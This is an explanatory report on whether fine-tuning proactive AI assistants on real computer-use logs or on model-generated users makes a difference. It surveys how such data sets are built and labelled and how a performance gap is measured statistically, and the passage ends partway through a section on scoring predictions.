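# Real interaction logs versus model-generated data for fine-tuning AI assistants: when a gap appears and why

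## Logged and generated training data for assistants

Developers fine-tune a general language model into an assistant by training it further on examples. Many of these examples show what users click, when they stop to ask for something, and how they phrase it. Developers can record real users or have a language model invent them. Recording is slow and intrusive, while inventing users takes little more than computing time. It therefore matters whether a model trained on invented users performs worse with real ones, and at which tasks.

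A proactive assistant decides by itself when to offer help and what to offer. For example, it might run in the background on a student's laptop, watch the screen, and guess whether the student wants help right now. People learn to ignore an assistant that speaks up too often, but they have to find help themselves if it stays quiet. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds a data set for this task from more than 500 hours of volunteers' ordinary computer use. Each example gives the model a summary of the past five minutes, the application and window title, the time, and the current screen as an image or as text. The model has to return a yes or no on whether the person needs help, and a category of need from a fixed list of 16, such as coding or translation.

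Here is one of their recorded moments next to a comparable example that a language model could write.

| | Taken from a log | Invented by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Past five minutes | Active in Microsoft Edge | Opened product pages for three AI assistants, then a blank document with the title "Comparison" |
| On screen now | Several tabs, one of them about Google Gemini; no readable text | A pricing page for Google Gemini |
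| Correct answer | No help needed | Help needed: comparing options |

The invented person has a purpose, and every step serves it. The real laptop user may have had one too, but the log doesn't show it. The logged example's answer comes from the fact that the user did not turn to an AI assistant at that moment. In the invented example, the same model generated both the person and the answer about what that person needed.

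The table's right-hand column is a little unfair, since a model can also write someone who idles. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses both recorded and generated data, and its raw recordings are rougher than the table suggests. In three consecutive entries, a browser is open for two seconds with no input; then someone spends ten seconds clicking, typing "swift ui", hitting the control key, typing "liebiao" (Chinese for "list", in Latin letters) and pressing Enter; and the third entry has zero length. For the training set, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invented the scenarios and the people in them. The prompt for the invented user includes the instruction "don't be overly predictable", and the prompt for the surroundings asks for occasional failures. Only an experiment can show whether instructions like these are enough.

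### The main terms

An *interaction log* is a time-ordered record of what a person did with a computer, an app or an assistant. *Generated data*, which most researchers call "synthetic data", are training examples in which a language model wrote the user's actions, words or needs.

*Behaviour prediction* is the task of predicting what a user will do, say or need next from what came before. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) defines it in a general form as predicting the next *h* events in a person's history from the last *k*, where each event pairs an action with an optional screenshot. In the paper's example, someone snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02, and the model might predict that they will snooze it again, then dismiss it, then open the phone. Guessing whether a student wants help is a narrow case of the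 same task, with a yes or no answer instead of an open-ended series of events.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains an existing model further to reproduce the target outputs in a set of examples. In the Edge example, the target is the text "no help needed". Each training step slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make this text more probable after that screen.

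*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to them. Where a layer of the model has a matrix of weights W, LoRA computes with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the setting that Tang and colleagues use, B and A together hold about 131,000. They list SFT and LoRA as alternatives, which can confuse a newcomer because LoRA restricts which numbers may change but keeps the same examples and targets.

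*Reinforcement learning* from a reward needs no target text. The model produces its own output, some procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The source of the score therefore matters a lot. Shaikh and colleagues have a second language model grade how closely the model's prediction of a person's next action matches what the person does. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lets the assistant put questions to a *user simulator*, a model that plays the user, and subtracts 0.5 from the score for every question that would send the user away to do extra work, such as reading documentation. Part of the reward therefore comes from a simulated user.

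### Four places where a model can stand in for a person

The word "synthetic" doesn't specify what the model wrote, which is the most important thing to know about the data. In the Edge example, a model could have generated any of four parts.

A model could write the user's actions or their timing, such as which tabs the person opens, in what order, and how long they stay on each. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) is a large-scale example that generates a week of activities for each of 1,000 invented people. It compares the overall mix of activities with real statistics on how people spend their time. That comparison covers averages, so it can't show whether the activities in any one invented day fit together as they would in a real one.

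A model can write the user's words. Sun and colleagues start from precise task descriptions in existing benchmarks and have a model make them vaguer, keeping the intent but removing the specifics, because real people rarely spell everything out. The simulated user keeps the precise version and uses it to answer the assistant's questions. *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark for personalised models, instead derives its questions from real requests on a commercial service platform and uses a model to write the long activity histories behind them.

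A model could write the label for a real action, or the reasoning that goes with it. In this case a person performed the action and the model only describes it. Shaikh and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to caption real screen recordings with lines like "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar". Tang and colleagues use one to mark which recorded events involve an AI assistant. A labeling mistake misdescribes what the person did, but the order and timing of the events still come from that person. Such data still count as interaction logs, even though a model has annotated every example. The distinction between logged and generated data is less clear when the label is a guess at what the person needed.

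A model can also write the assistant's reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a move from collections such as Natural Instructions, where people wrote the instructions for 61 tasks, to collections such as Unnatural Instructions, where a model writes both the requests and the replies. A model-written reply alone is little evidence of whether a real person took part in the conversation, because any log of people chatting with an AI assistant also contains model-written replies.

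Projects often mix logged and generated data. *SimTrace* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes anonymised sessions from online shops and has an AI agent re-enact them in a working copy of the shop. The real shopper's sequence of searches, product views and cart changes guides the agent, which generates the individual clicks and a written reason for each. Calling the result "real" or "synthetic" would mislead, so readers need to be told that only the outline of the behaviour came from a person.

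### Predicting people and serving them

Developers train on user data for two different purposes that are often confused: predicting what users will do and responding to them well. Someone who has snoozed an alarm three times will probably snooze it again, so a good predictor should forecast that, but a good assistant might mention that the person has a meeting at nine.

A log of people's choices contains the right answers for predicting what they will do, even when the choices were foolish, but it often doesn't show how an assistant should help them. A student who never asks for help may have needed it badly, but the log shows only that the student didn't ask. A model that learns from this log to stay quiet has learned the student's habits correctly but may still be a poor assistant.

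The way researchers score their models shows what they are aiming for, sometimes more clearly than their introductions do. Tang and colleagues want to build helpful assistants, but they grade the content of an offer by how closely it resembles the question the user went on to ask, which measures prediction. Sun and colleagues add up rewards for completing the task, not burdening the user with questions, and respecting the user's stated preferences. None of these rewards depends on guessing what the user would type next. Lu and colleagues fall between these two approaches in their 2024 *Proactive Agent* project, where they count a success when the user accepts an offer, and also when the assistant stays silent and the user needed nothing.

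Predicting what people do and assisting them may well call for different data. A predictor has to reproduce people's hesitation, detours and unfinished tasks. An assistant needs a wide range of requests with good replies, but it is less obvious that it needs examples of this messy behavior. If it doesn't, that is a reason to expect generated data to work better for training assistants than for training predictors. However, an assistant trained only on tidy requests may handle untidy ones poorly, because of a mismatch between training and use that researchers call a distribution shift.

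### Why developers generate users, and why logs are scarce

Meta had trouble collecting logs in 2026, even from its own staff. In April it told US employees that a new tool would capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of their screens, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A spokesperson told LeadDev that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers (*Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and some worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta then suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across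 the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

Volunteers are more willing, but they are few and seldom typical. Those in *ProAgentBench* were mostly students. They reviewed their own screenshots and could delete any of them, and software filtered out banking and medical applications beforehand. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering may remove whole kinds of activity, so logs can have gaps too. Taking one screenshot per second, as they did, can also miss very short interactions.

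The recordings also need descriptions of what they show. For *Learning Next Action Predictors*, two of the researchers wrote 354 descriptions by hand to cover three ten-minute recordings. The main data set contains 1,800 hours of phone use by 20 people, which is probably why they used a model to caption it.

Real interaction logs from online shopping are hard to get, partly because large platforms keep theirs private and small shops have too little traffic to produce useful ones. Public data sets tend to be either large or detailed, but not both. *SimTrace*'s comparison lists about 9 million sessions for YOOCHOOSE, which records little beyond product identifiers, and 692 for OPeRA, which records detailed on-screen actions.

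Generated users avoid some of these problems. A developer whose product has no users yet has no logs to collect, and *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* offers simulation for this early stage. Generation can also broaden coverage. The *SimTrace* data span five simulated shops and four languages, including Turkish and Hindi. Privacy is another reason to generate data. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) argues for running proactive assistants on the user's own device, because they observe people continuously. If those observations stay on the device, the developer would have no logs to train on.

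Reinforcement learning adds a practical reason to use simulated users, since the assistant needs someone to talk to while it learns. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats training with simulated users as a distinct paradigm. Sun and colleagues train for 200 steps with a batch size of 64, which comes to at least 12,800 attempts at a task, with a simulated user available to answer questions. Few developers could find people to fill that role for so many attempts.

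Developers who generate data in these ways still have to collect some real logs, though possibly far fewer than they would otherwise. *SimTrace* and *LUNAR* both start from real records, and the generator in *Proactive Agent* works from examples based on recorded events.

### The question in testable form

Whether real data are better is too vague a question to test, because a model trained on logs may do better than another model for other reasons. It may have had more examples or started out stronger, or the other model may have had no training on the task.

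A usable version goes like this. Take one base model, one training recipe and one fixed number of examples. Train one copy on logged examples and another on generated ones. Then test both on real behaviour that neither copy saw in training, and compare the scores:

gap = score after training on logs − score after training on generated data

In a matched comparison, only the source of the training data differs. *PersonaForge* (2026) fine-tunes the model Qwen3.5-27B on 6,300 generated conversations and, separately, on the same amount of data from real users' interactions with agents. Tang and colleagues run a matched comparison for the laptop assistant.

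Other comparisons look similar but test different things. *Proactive Agent* compares its fine-tuned models with the same models given only a prompt, which shows whether training on its data helps but not whether recordings would have helped more. Shaikh and colleagues compare several ways of learning from the same logs, so they test the method rather than the source of the data.

Generated examples can differ from real ones in several ways at once, so even a well-matched comparison, which gives only one number, can't show which difference caused a gap. Ideally, researchers would replace one part of the real data at a time. For example, they could keep a person's actions and use a model to generate only the timing, or use a model to rewrite only the wording of a session. They could then trace a gap to the timing, the order of actions, the unfinished work, the wording or the user's reactions.

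## How activity logs and generated scenarios become training examples

To replace real data one part at a time, we first need to know which parts are real. A screen recording has no labels showing when the user needs help, or even when they open the Downloads folder. To make it usable for training, someone or something has to cut it into pieces, describe each piece and attach an answer. In current projects, a language model does most of that work. Many generated data sets, meanwhile, start from recordings or from tasks that people wrote.

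### From screenshots to a yes or no

The recordings in ProAgentBench come from LifeTrace, a program that volunteers ran on their own Windows and Mac computers during a month of data collection. It saves a screenshot every second and logs the active application and its window title. It then splits the stream into events, starting a new one when the person switches applications. Tang and colleagues drop events shorter than three seconds because these rarely contain a real exchange with an AI assistant. This rule is reasonable for finding chats, but it also removes the quick glances at other windows that are common in ordinary computer use.

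Privacy screening comes before any labelling. First, Qwen3-VL-Plus, a vision-language model, rates each screenshot as safe, moderate or high risk and recommends keeping, blurring or deleting it. The volunteers then review only the screenshots that the model recommended keeping. They can catch a private image that it missed but can't restore a harmless one that it marked for deletion, so mistakes tend towards removing too much. Finally, fixed rules search for phone numbers, email addresses and ID numbers. If several screenshots from one event are deleted, the neighbouring screenshots are checked again. A description of the scene replaces each high-risk screenshot in the data, so the log includes some generated text.

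Next, the same model identifies events in which somebody used an AI assistant. For each event, it receives up to six screenshots (the first three and the last three), some of the text on them, the application name, the window title and the duration. It must classify whether the event shows an AI assistant in use, name the assistant, write a summary of at most 20 words and transcribe the conversation. Of the 28,528 events in the data set, 7,222 involve an AI assistant. At one screenshot per second, six images may cover only a few seconds at either end of a long chat, so the transcripts of long chats are probably incomplete. This matters because an assistant's suggestion is later scored on how closely it resembles the user's transcribed question.

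Tang and colleagues report a 97.6% success rate for this labelling, based on a manual check of 100 random events. One label per event would give a whole-number percentage, so the figure presumably covers several labels per event. Only about 25 of the 100 events would have involved an AI assistant, which is a small sample for judging the labels that matter most.

The great strength of the data set is that the person's own behaviour determines whether help was wanted, and the model only has to detect it. However, the researchers pick quiet moments that resemble the moments before a request and leave out periods of inactivity, so that a model can't score well just by detecting that nobody is at the keyboard. The examples therefore contain a different mix of moments from the one an assistant would encounter over a working day.

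### From bursts of input to captions

In NAPsack, the recording pipeline of Shaikh and colleagues, the target is whatever the person does next, so no decision about help is needed, but every action must have a description.

NAPsack takes screenshots continuously and can also record clicks, mouse movements, scrolling and typing. It groups neighbouring inputs of the same kind into bursts, so two clicks in quick succession count as one burst, and keeps screenshots from before and after each burst. It then puts the bursts and screenshots into one sequence, splits it into chunks of 60 frames and passes each chunk to a vision-language model. The model combines neighbouring frames into actions and writes a caption for each action. Each training example contains a screenshot, a caption and any inputs recorded between that screenshot and the next.

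Shaikh and colleagues checked the captions against the hand-written descriptions of the three desktop sessions. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, scored how well they matched on 45 stretches of eight actions each, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). Two of the researchers also compared captions in pairs and picked the better match in each.

| Captioning method | Score from the judge model | Win rate with human judges | Storage |
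|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session in one prompt | 0.48 | 19.2% | 295 MB |
| Chunks of 60 frames | 0.57 | 45.4% | 295 MB |
| Chunks, keeping only frames around an input | 0.60 | 49.6% | 76 MB |
| The same, plus the recorded inputs | 0.70 | 85.8% | 76 MB |

The recorded inputs help with short keyboard actions, such as a single terminal command, which frames alone can miss. A description that scores around 0.7 can still differ from what the person did. In one sequence that scored 0.72, the person had clicked a thumbnail in a "Key Moments" section, but the candidate description was of a click on the video's timeline to skip forward. The two actions have much the same purpose, but a model learning to predict clicks would learn the wrong one.

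The phone recordings, which make up the main data set, come from an older project that collected about 170 million screenshots from 257 adults. Shaikh and colleagues selected 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks, and NAPsack turned their 1.9 million screenshots into 359,219 captioned actions. The older project had not recorded taps or typing, which the best method in the table requires, so NAPsack selected frames by how much the image changed. So neither the 0.70 nor the 0.60 applies to the phone captions, which also describe a different kind of device.

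Caption errors are hard to spot afterwards because the captions are both the history the model reads and the future it has to predict. If the captioning model regularly mistakes one kind of action for another, a predictor that learns the same mistake is scored as correct. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that such errors carry through into training and prediction.

Unlike ProAgentBench, they protect privacy by restricting access rather than by filtering. Their data include banking and private messages, so they work only on infrastructure that their university has approved for personal data. They released the recording software so that others can collect their own data. Filtering would have removed some of these episodes, but restricted access makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. The recordings date from March and April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so a search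 for moments when the person turned to an AI assistant, which ProAgentBench uses as the sign of need, would find almost none.

### Scenarios that grow from a seed job

The 2024 generator of Lu and colleagues starts with records of real computer use and seed jobs supplied by human annotators. A program based on ActivityWatch, an open-source activity tracker, collects the records, and a language model rewrites them as plain sentences. GPT-4o expands the seed jobs into many more jobs in coding, writing and daily life, lists what each might involve (a browser, some files, a smart light switch) and adds details such as the date. It then writes example events for each resulting scenario, using the recorded events as a pattern.

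After that the simulation runs in a loop. A model playing the user describes the person's next step in the job. A second model, playing the environment, turns this into individual events and updates the state of files and programs. A third plays the assistant and either offers to do something or stays silent. If the user accepts an offer, the assistant carries out the task inside the simulation, which creates more events. The loop produced 6,790 training events from 136 scenarios. The 233 test events come from real recordings.

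The environment prompt requires each event to follow logically from the one before. Real activity is often harder to interpret. In one annotated example, a person opens a new browser tab, switches to a code editor about three seconds later, and does nothing there for the next four seconds. The assistant offers personalised search recommendations, then a new terminal, then help with writing code. The label marks all three offers as unwanted.

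Human annotators made such judgements for 1,760 entries. Nine language models proposed tasks for each event, and three annotators voted to accept or reject each of a selection of the proposals. They could reject all of them if they saw nothing to help with. The annotators read about someone's activity afterwards, so the label records whether help looked useful to an observer, which may differ from whether the person wanted it. Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on 1,640 of the entries to take over the judging.

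The judge fine-tuned on the annotations agreed with the annotators' majority on 92% of the 120 held-out test entries, compared with 51% for GPT-4o given only a prompt. GPT-4o accepted every needless offer of help and nearly every silence where the annotators thought help was due. Using it to label generated training data would have taught an assistant that both errors were acceptable.

### A simulated user who knows more than the request

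UserVille, the simulator of Sun and colleagues, generates conversations, not screen activity, while the assistant trains. The simulated user's replies depend on what the assistant has just asked, so there is no fixed set of user behaviour to inspect beforehand.

The training examples start from existing benchmark tasks in software engineering and web research. Each task appears in training 13 times, once in its precise form and 12 times as a vague request from users with different preferences. GPT-5-Nano is the *role-played user*, an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user. There are 20 preferences, such as wanting no questions at all, and eight of them are kept out of training to test whether the assistant can adapt to new ones.

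In this setting the user has already asked for help, so the remaining issue is which questions the assistant may ask. A question is low effort if the precise task description contains the answer, medium effort if it doesn't and the user has to reply "I don't know", and high effort if the user would have to look something up. The simulated user assigns these categories. The assistant earns a bonus of 0.05 when all its questions are low effort and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question. Simple rules, such as counting questions, check six of the 20 preferences, and a model applies a written rubric to the other 14.

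The original task description therefore largely determines whether a question is welcome. A real programmer may know much that the description leaves out, and may find some questions tiresome even when they know the answer. When 33 people with programming experience tried the trained assistant and two others, the trained assistant asked more high-effort questions. Sun and colleagues partly attribute this to a gap between simulated and real effort.

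Tang and colleagues cite this method as the source of the generated examples in their matched comparison. UserVille produces no window titles, screenshots or five-minute histories, so they must have adapted it considerably. Their result is therefore not a test of the original UserVille.

### Recorded screens with invented preferences

Shao, Bian and colleagues built another data set, OSWorld-Persona, so that researchers could study personalised assistants without collecting anyone's private activity (*Deep Personalization*, 2026). It combines existing screen recordings with model-generated labels for whether the person at the computer would have wanted help.

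The recordings come from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer. It has 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim, and the typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of them, drawing on online discussions, tutorials and their own work. The team also asked a language model for ideas, but these tended to include unrealistic files, combine unrelated operations and leave loopholes in the scoring. The tasks in OSWorld-Persona are therefore closer to real work than model-written scenarios usually are.

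It is more doubtful that a person performed the actions. *OSWorld 2.0* released recordings of AI agents attempting the tasks, and Shao and colleagues describe their source as "trajectories", the usual term for such attempts. The "user" on screen is therefore probably an AI agent. The best agent in the original tests completed only 20.6% of the tasks, and agents often guessed when they should have asked. If OSWorld-Persona uses these attempts, its recordings are genuine, but they show the actions of AI agents rather than people.

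Another model, Kimi-K2.6, assigns the labels in two steps. It first describes up to five frames and the likely goal without any information about the user. It then reads that description together with a persona, a short text on how much help this user likes, and answers yes or no to whether help is needed. It repeats the decision twice, and an example stays in the set only if all three answers agree, which removes many borderline cases. Human reviewers then check the yes answers and drop any for which they find no supporting context. They don't review the no answers, so if the model misses a need, the example stays in the data as "no help needed".

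Four personas share the 108 recordings. Each is a fictional person described in a few sentences, and these descriptions largely determine when help is labeled as "needed". By the published counts, the answer is yes 5% of the time for the persona who wants to learn, 11% for the one who likes to receive drafts, 40% for the one who prefers automation and 78% for the one who hands over whole sub-tasks.

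Even those sentences don't fully explain the labels. Shao and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-9B, the exact persona that Kimi-K2.6 had used. It reached an F1 score of 0.39, where 1 means it found every need and raised no false alarms. Adapting the same model to the labelled examples, without showing it the persona, raised the score to between 0.46 and 0.48. The examples may have taught it Kimi-K2.6's own threshold for interrupting, or the smaller model may be worse at applying a written persona. This test compares an adapted model with a prompted one, so it can't show whether labels from real users would have worked better.

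Developers can avoid guessing at the label by choosing the correct answer before they generate the example. In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) do this for a test in which an assistant keeps a user's calendar up to date from chat messages. They first generate a timeline of appointments that people make, move and cancel, and a language model then writes chats to fit it, so the right calendar entry is known at every step. To make the chats less tidy, they add irrelevant messages, unrelated conversations and slang. The labels are about as reliable as labels can be, but the chats are messy only in the ways the researchers thought to include.

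The other way to get labels is to ask the person. Shao and colleagues also had ten people use their assistant for a week during everyday work. A thumbs-up marked an offer as wanted, a thumbs-down or a dismissal marked it as unwanted, and a direct request while the assistant was silent counted as a missed need. These labels are more direct than any in the data sets above, though they still miss people who wanted help and never asked. The researchers collected only the feedback and left the screen activity on participants' own devices, so other developers can't train on the labels together with the activity they refer to.

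### Which parts come from people

Of the five main data sets in this section, only ProAgentBench bases its label for wanted help on something the recorded person did.

| Data set | Task or situation | User's actions | Description of the actions | Decision that help was wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgentBench (Tang and colleagues) | Recorded | Recorded | Model-written summaries | Recorded: the person turned to an AI assistant, as detected by a model |
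| NAPsack phone data (Shaikh and colleagues) | Recorded | Recorded | Model-written captions | None |
| 2024 generator (Lu and colleagues) | Model-written, from human seed jobs | Model-written, from recorded examples | Model-written | Human annotators, then a model trained on their votes |
| UserVille (Sun and colleagues) | Existing benchmark tasks; a model makes most requests vague | Model-written replies | None | Not applicable; a model rates the assistant's questions |
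| OSWorld-Persona (Shao and colleagues) | Mostly human-written | Recorded, probably from an AI agent | Model-written | A model with a persona; humans check only the yes answers |

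## How a gap between the two kinds of data is measured

A developer with 1,000 logged examples and 1,000 generated ones can compare them in three ways. The cheapest is to measure how much the two data sets differ. A more informative way is to train a model on each and test which one predicts real behaviour better. The most expensive is to let people use the resulting assistants. A difference found in one way may not show up in the others. Two very different data sets can train equally good models, and users can still find an assistant irritating even if its model predicts behaviour better.

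### Comparing the data sets themselves

Researchers compare data sets on measures such as how varied the wording is, how strongly events cluster in time (burstiness), and how far apart two distributions of behaviour are. They can use these measures to detect that a generator leaves something out, but not to tell whether the omission hurts a model trained on its data.

In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated more than 10,000 conversations between simulated users and an assistant. They compared these with ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people had with ChatGPT, using Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of each conversation overlaps with the others. The generated chats scored 0.056 and ShareGPT scored 0.107, so by this measure the generated chats are more varied. But the pipeline deliberately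 adds typos and vague phrasing, which may lower the overlap by itself. Ma and colleagues also did not train a matching model on ShareGPT for comparison.

The ranking can also depend on which real people are sampled. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, measured how much users differ from one another in their interests and preferences. Real users of WildChat, another collection of ChatGPT conversations, scored 0.656, below the 0.706 for PersonaLens, a generated data set. After the researchers filtered the real users and picked 5,000 for variety, their score rose to 0.737.

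Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, split the distance between two data sets into two parts and checked both against the accuracy of trained models. They turn each text into a point in space with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and then compute

fidelity = exp(−N / κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N) / κ)

Here N is the average distance from an evaluated text to its nearest neighbour in the reference set. W is the average distance when the evaluated texts must also cover the whole reference set evenly. κ is the typical distance between two reference texts. For example, a data set that repeats one realistic problem a thousand times has high fidelity and low diversity.

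For the test, GPT-4.1 wrote variants of problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions. It started from between 0.1% and 10% of the originals, which gave seven data sets of similar size but different diversity. The more diverse the set, the more accurate a small model was after fine-tuning on it (correlation 0.973). Fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy (−0.670, p = 0.099), but the seven sets barely differed in fidelity, so the test could easily have missed an effect. A further set, with one generated variant of every original problem, trained a better model than the originals did. Fidelity may matter more for a model that predicts what people do, because its predictions have to match their behaviour, whereas maths questions only have to be varied and solvable.

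How the data look to a human reader is an even poorer guide. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) describes training inputs that turn into fragments in mixed scripts when decoded into words, although the model learns from them. The decoding loses information, so the text a reader sees isn't exactly what the model was trained on.

### The matched comparison and its controls

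Researchers in other fields call the matched design "train on synthetic, test on real" and compare it with "train on real, test on real", as in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Trip Data Generation in Public Transport* (2025). Only the source of the training data differs between the two. Tang and colleagues trained on 741 logged examples and on 741 generated ones, making three passes through each set with the same learning rate and batch size.

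The measured gap is still specific to the model that was trained. *Synthetic Data* (2020) warns that a simple statistical method might do equally well on both kinds of data while a more flexible one does much worse on generated data. Tang and colleagues used two base models, perhaps for this reason, which is better than using only one.

A careful matched comparison also has to control whose records are in the test set and when they were made. Splitting by user puts all of a person's records on one side, so the model is tested on people who were not in its training data. Splitting by time trains on earlier records and tests on later ones, as in real use. Tang and colleagues split by time and keep each user's history separate from the others. If the same volunteers appear on both sides of the split, the model trained on logs may have learned their habits, which it could not have learned from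 invented users. Part of a gap would then come from training on these particular people.

Another control is to include hard negatives, the usual name for lookalike quiet moments such as those that Tang and colleagues picked.

Comparing a model with a trivial baseline helps show whether its score is as good as it looks. The accuracy, precision and recall that Tang and colleagues report for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B imply that help was wanted in half of the test items. A program that always answers "yes" would therefore have 50% precision and 100% recall, giving it an F1 score of 66.7%, the same as the untrained Llama's.

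Chance also affects training, because the examples are shuffled and some starting weights may be random. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained each model twice and plotted the range. Two runs are few, but Tang and colleagues give only one figure per setting, with no range.

Finally, a comparison should use more than one generator. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a small Qwen model gained most from text it had generated itself, less from text by a larger model in the same family, and least from text by a model in a different family. Similarity to the test questions did not explain the gains. A developer who finds a gap using only one generator may therefore learn little about generated data in general.

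The result also depends on which real data is used. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on several sets of human preference data, recording which of two replies people liked better. With one set, in which trained annotators compared assistant replies, models improved steadily as the budget grew. With another, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, they did worse than the untrained model in all three model families.

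### Equal numbers or equal budgets

Developers usually have a fixed budget rather than a fixed number of examples. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference example costs about $1.30, while a generated one costs about $0.01 for general helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries. At those prices, $100 buys 76 human examples or nearly 10,000 generated ones for general helpfulness. Almost all the cost of the generated data came from having a model judge each pair of replies 32 times, rather than from writing the replies.

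The score was a *win rate*, the share of cases in which a judge model preferred the trained model's reply to a reference reply. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, generated data matched or beat each human source. On helpfulness, the best human source exceeded the highest score for generated data only at $13,000, and only in two of the three model families. On summaries, the best human source never reached the highest score for generated data.

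Price doesn't explain the whole gap. One Qwen model reached a win rate of 0.53 with 12,000 human summary examples, lower than it reached with a few hundred dollars' worth of generated data. That money buys roughly 10,000 to 20,000 generated examples, so the two datasets were not far apart in size. The human price is also an estimate, based on what another project paid crowdworkers for labelled pairs of replies. For logs of computer use, more of the money probably goes to recruitment and privacy review.

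Developers can also mix the two. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested mixtures on eight fact-checking and question-answering data sets. Replacing 90% of the human examples with generated ones reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. Adding as few as 125 human examples improved a model otherwise trained only on generated data, and matching the gain from a little human data took about ten times as many generated examples. Banerjee and colleagues found no such benefit when they split $13,000 between the two sources, but their mixtures already contained thousands of human examples, so they did not test the effect of adding the first hundred.

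### The recovered share

A developer may care less about the gap than about how much of the benefit generated data deliver. The recovered share expresses this as

recovered share = (generated − baseline) / (real − baseline)

The recovered share is the improvement from fine-tuning on generated data divided by the improvement from fine-tuning on real logs. Both improvements are measured from the model's score before fine-tuning, and all three scores come from the same real test set. If accuracy starts at 50%, reaches 58% with generated data and 70% with logs, the recovered share is 8/20, or 40%. The formula has the same form as "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) takes from Burns and colleagues, who used it to measure how well a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels.

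The ratio of the gain from generated data to the gain from real data is unstable when real data help only a little. If real logs raise accuracy from 50% to 52% and generated data raise it to 51%, the ratio is 50%, but one more correct answer in a hundred from the model trained on generated data would make it 100%.

The recovered share is meaningless when training on real data makes the model worse. In the summary experiment, the Qwen model's win rate fell from 0.41 to 0.28 after training on 769 human examples. A generated data set that raised it from 0.41 to 0.54 would have a recovered share of −100%, even though 0.54 is the highest of the three win rates. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the related ratio invalid when the baseline beats the supposed ceiling.

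A very weak baseline causes the opposite problem. Two of Banerjee and colleagues' base models could hardly summarise before training, so any data that taught them to produce a summary would recover a large share, even if it captured nothing about what people prefer. It is safer to publish the three scores next to the ratio.

### Is a six-point gap real?

Suppose that a model trained on generated data gets 60% of its test items right and one trained on logs gets 66%. Each model answers its own set of 400 independent items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* items as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 2.4 points for each model. The error of the difference combines the two:

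√(2.45² + 2.37²) ≈ 3.4 points

The measured gap is 6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true gap could lie anywhere from −0.7 to 12.7 points. Because that range includes zero, the result doesn't establish that a gap exists.

If both models answer the same 400 items, much of this uncertainty disappears, because neither can get an easier test by chance. The standard error then depends on how often one model is right where the other is wrong. Suppose the log-trained model alone is right on 44 items and the other model alone is right on 20. The gap is still 24 items, or six points, but its standard error falls to 2.0 points.

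| Test | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 400 items | 3.4 points | −0.7 to 12.7 |
| Same 400 items, with the rule of thumb below | 2.4 points | 1.2 to 10.8 |
| Same 400 items, one model right and the other wrong on 64 | 2.0 points | 2.1 to 9.9 |

Papers rarely publish the item-by-item results that this calculation needs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and offered a rule of thumb that, on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same items is about as large as that of one model alone. Readers can use it to check a published gap without those results.

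Items from the same person are not fully independent. Someone who never asks for help contributes a hundred similar items, and a model that gets one of them right tends to get most of the others right too. Miller's remedy is to calculate the standard error by cluster, treating each person here as one cluster. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the simple one. With an increase that large, the six-point gap would not be statistically significant even in the table's last row.

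Many test sets in this field are small. Lu and colleagues test on 233 real events, so an accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of about 3 points before accounting for any clustering. Standard error formulas also don't cover random variation between training runs, which is why repeated runs are a separate control.

### Scoring a prediction

The size of a gap also depends on what counts as a correct prediction.

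Exact match counts a prediction as correct only if it is identical to what the person did. It works well for a click on a known button or a choice from a fixed list of needs. It is too strict for free text, since two people can ask the same question in different words.

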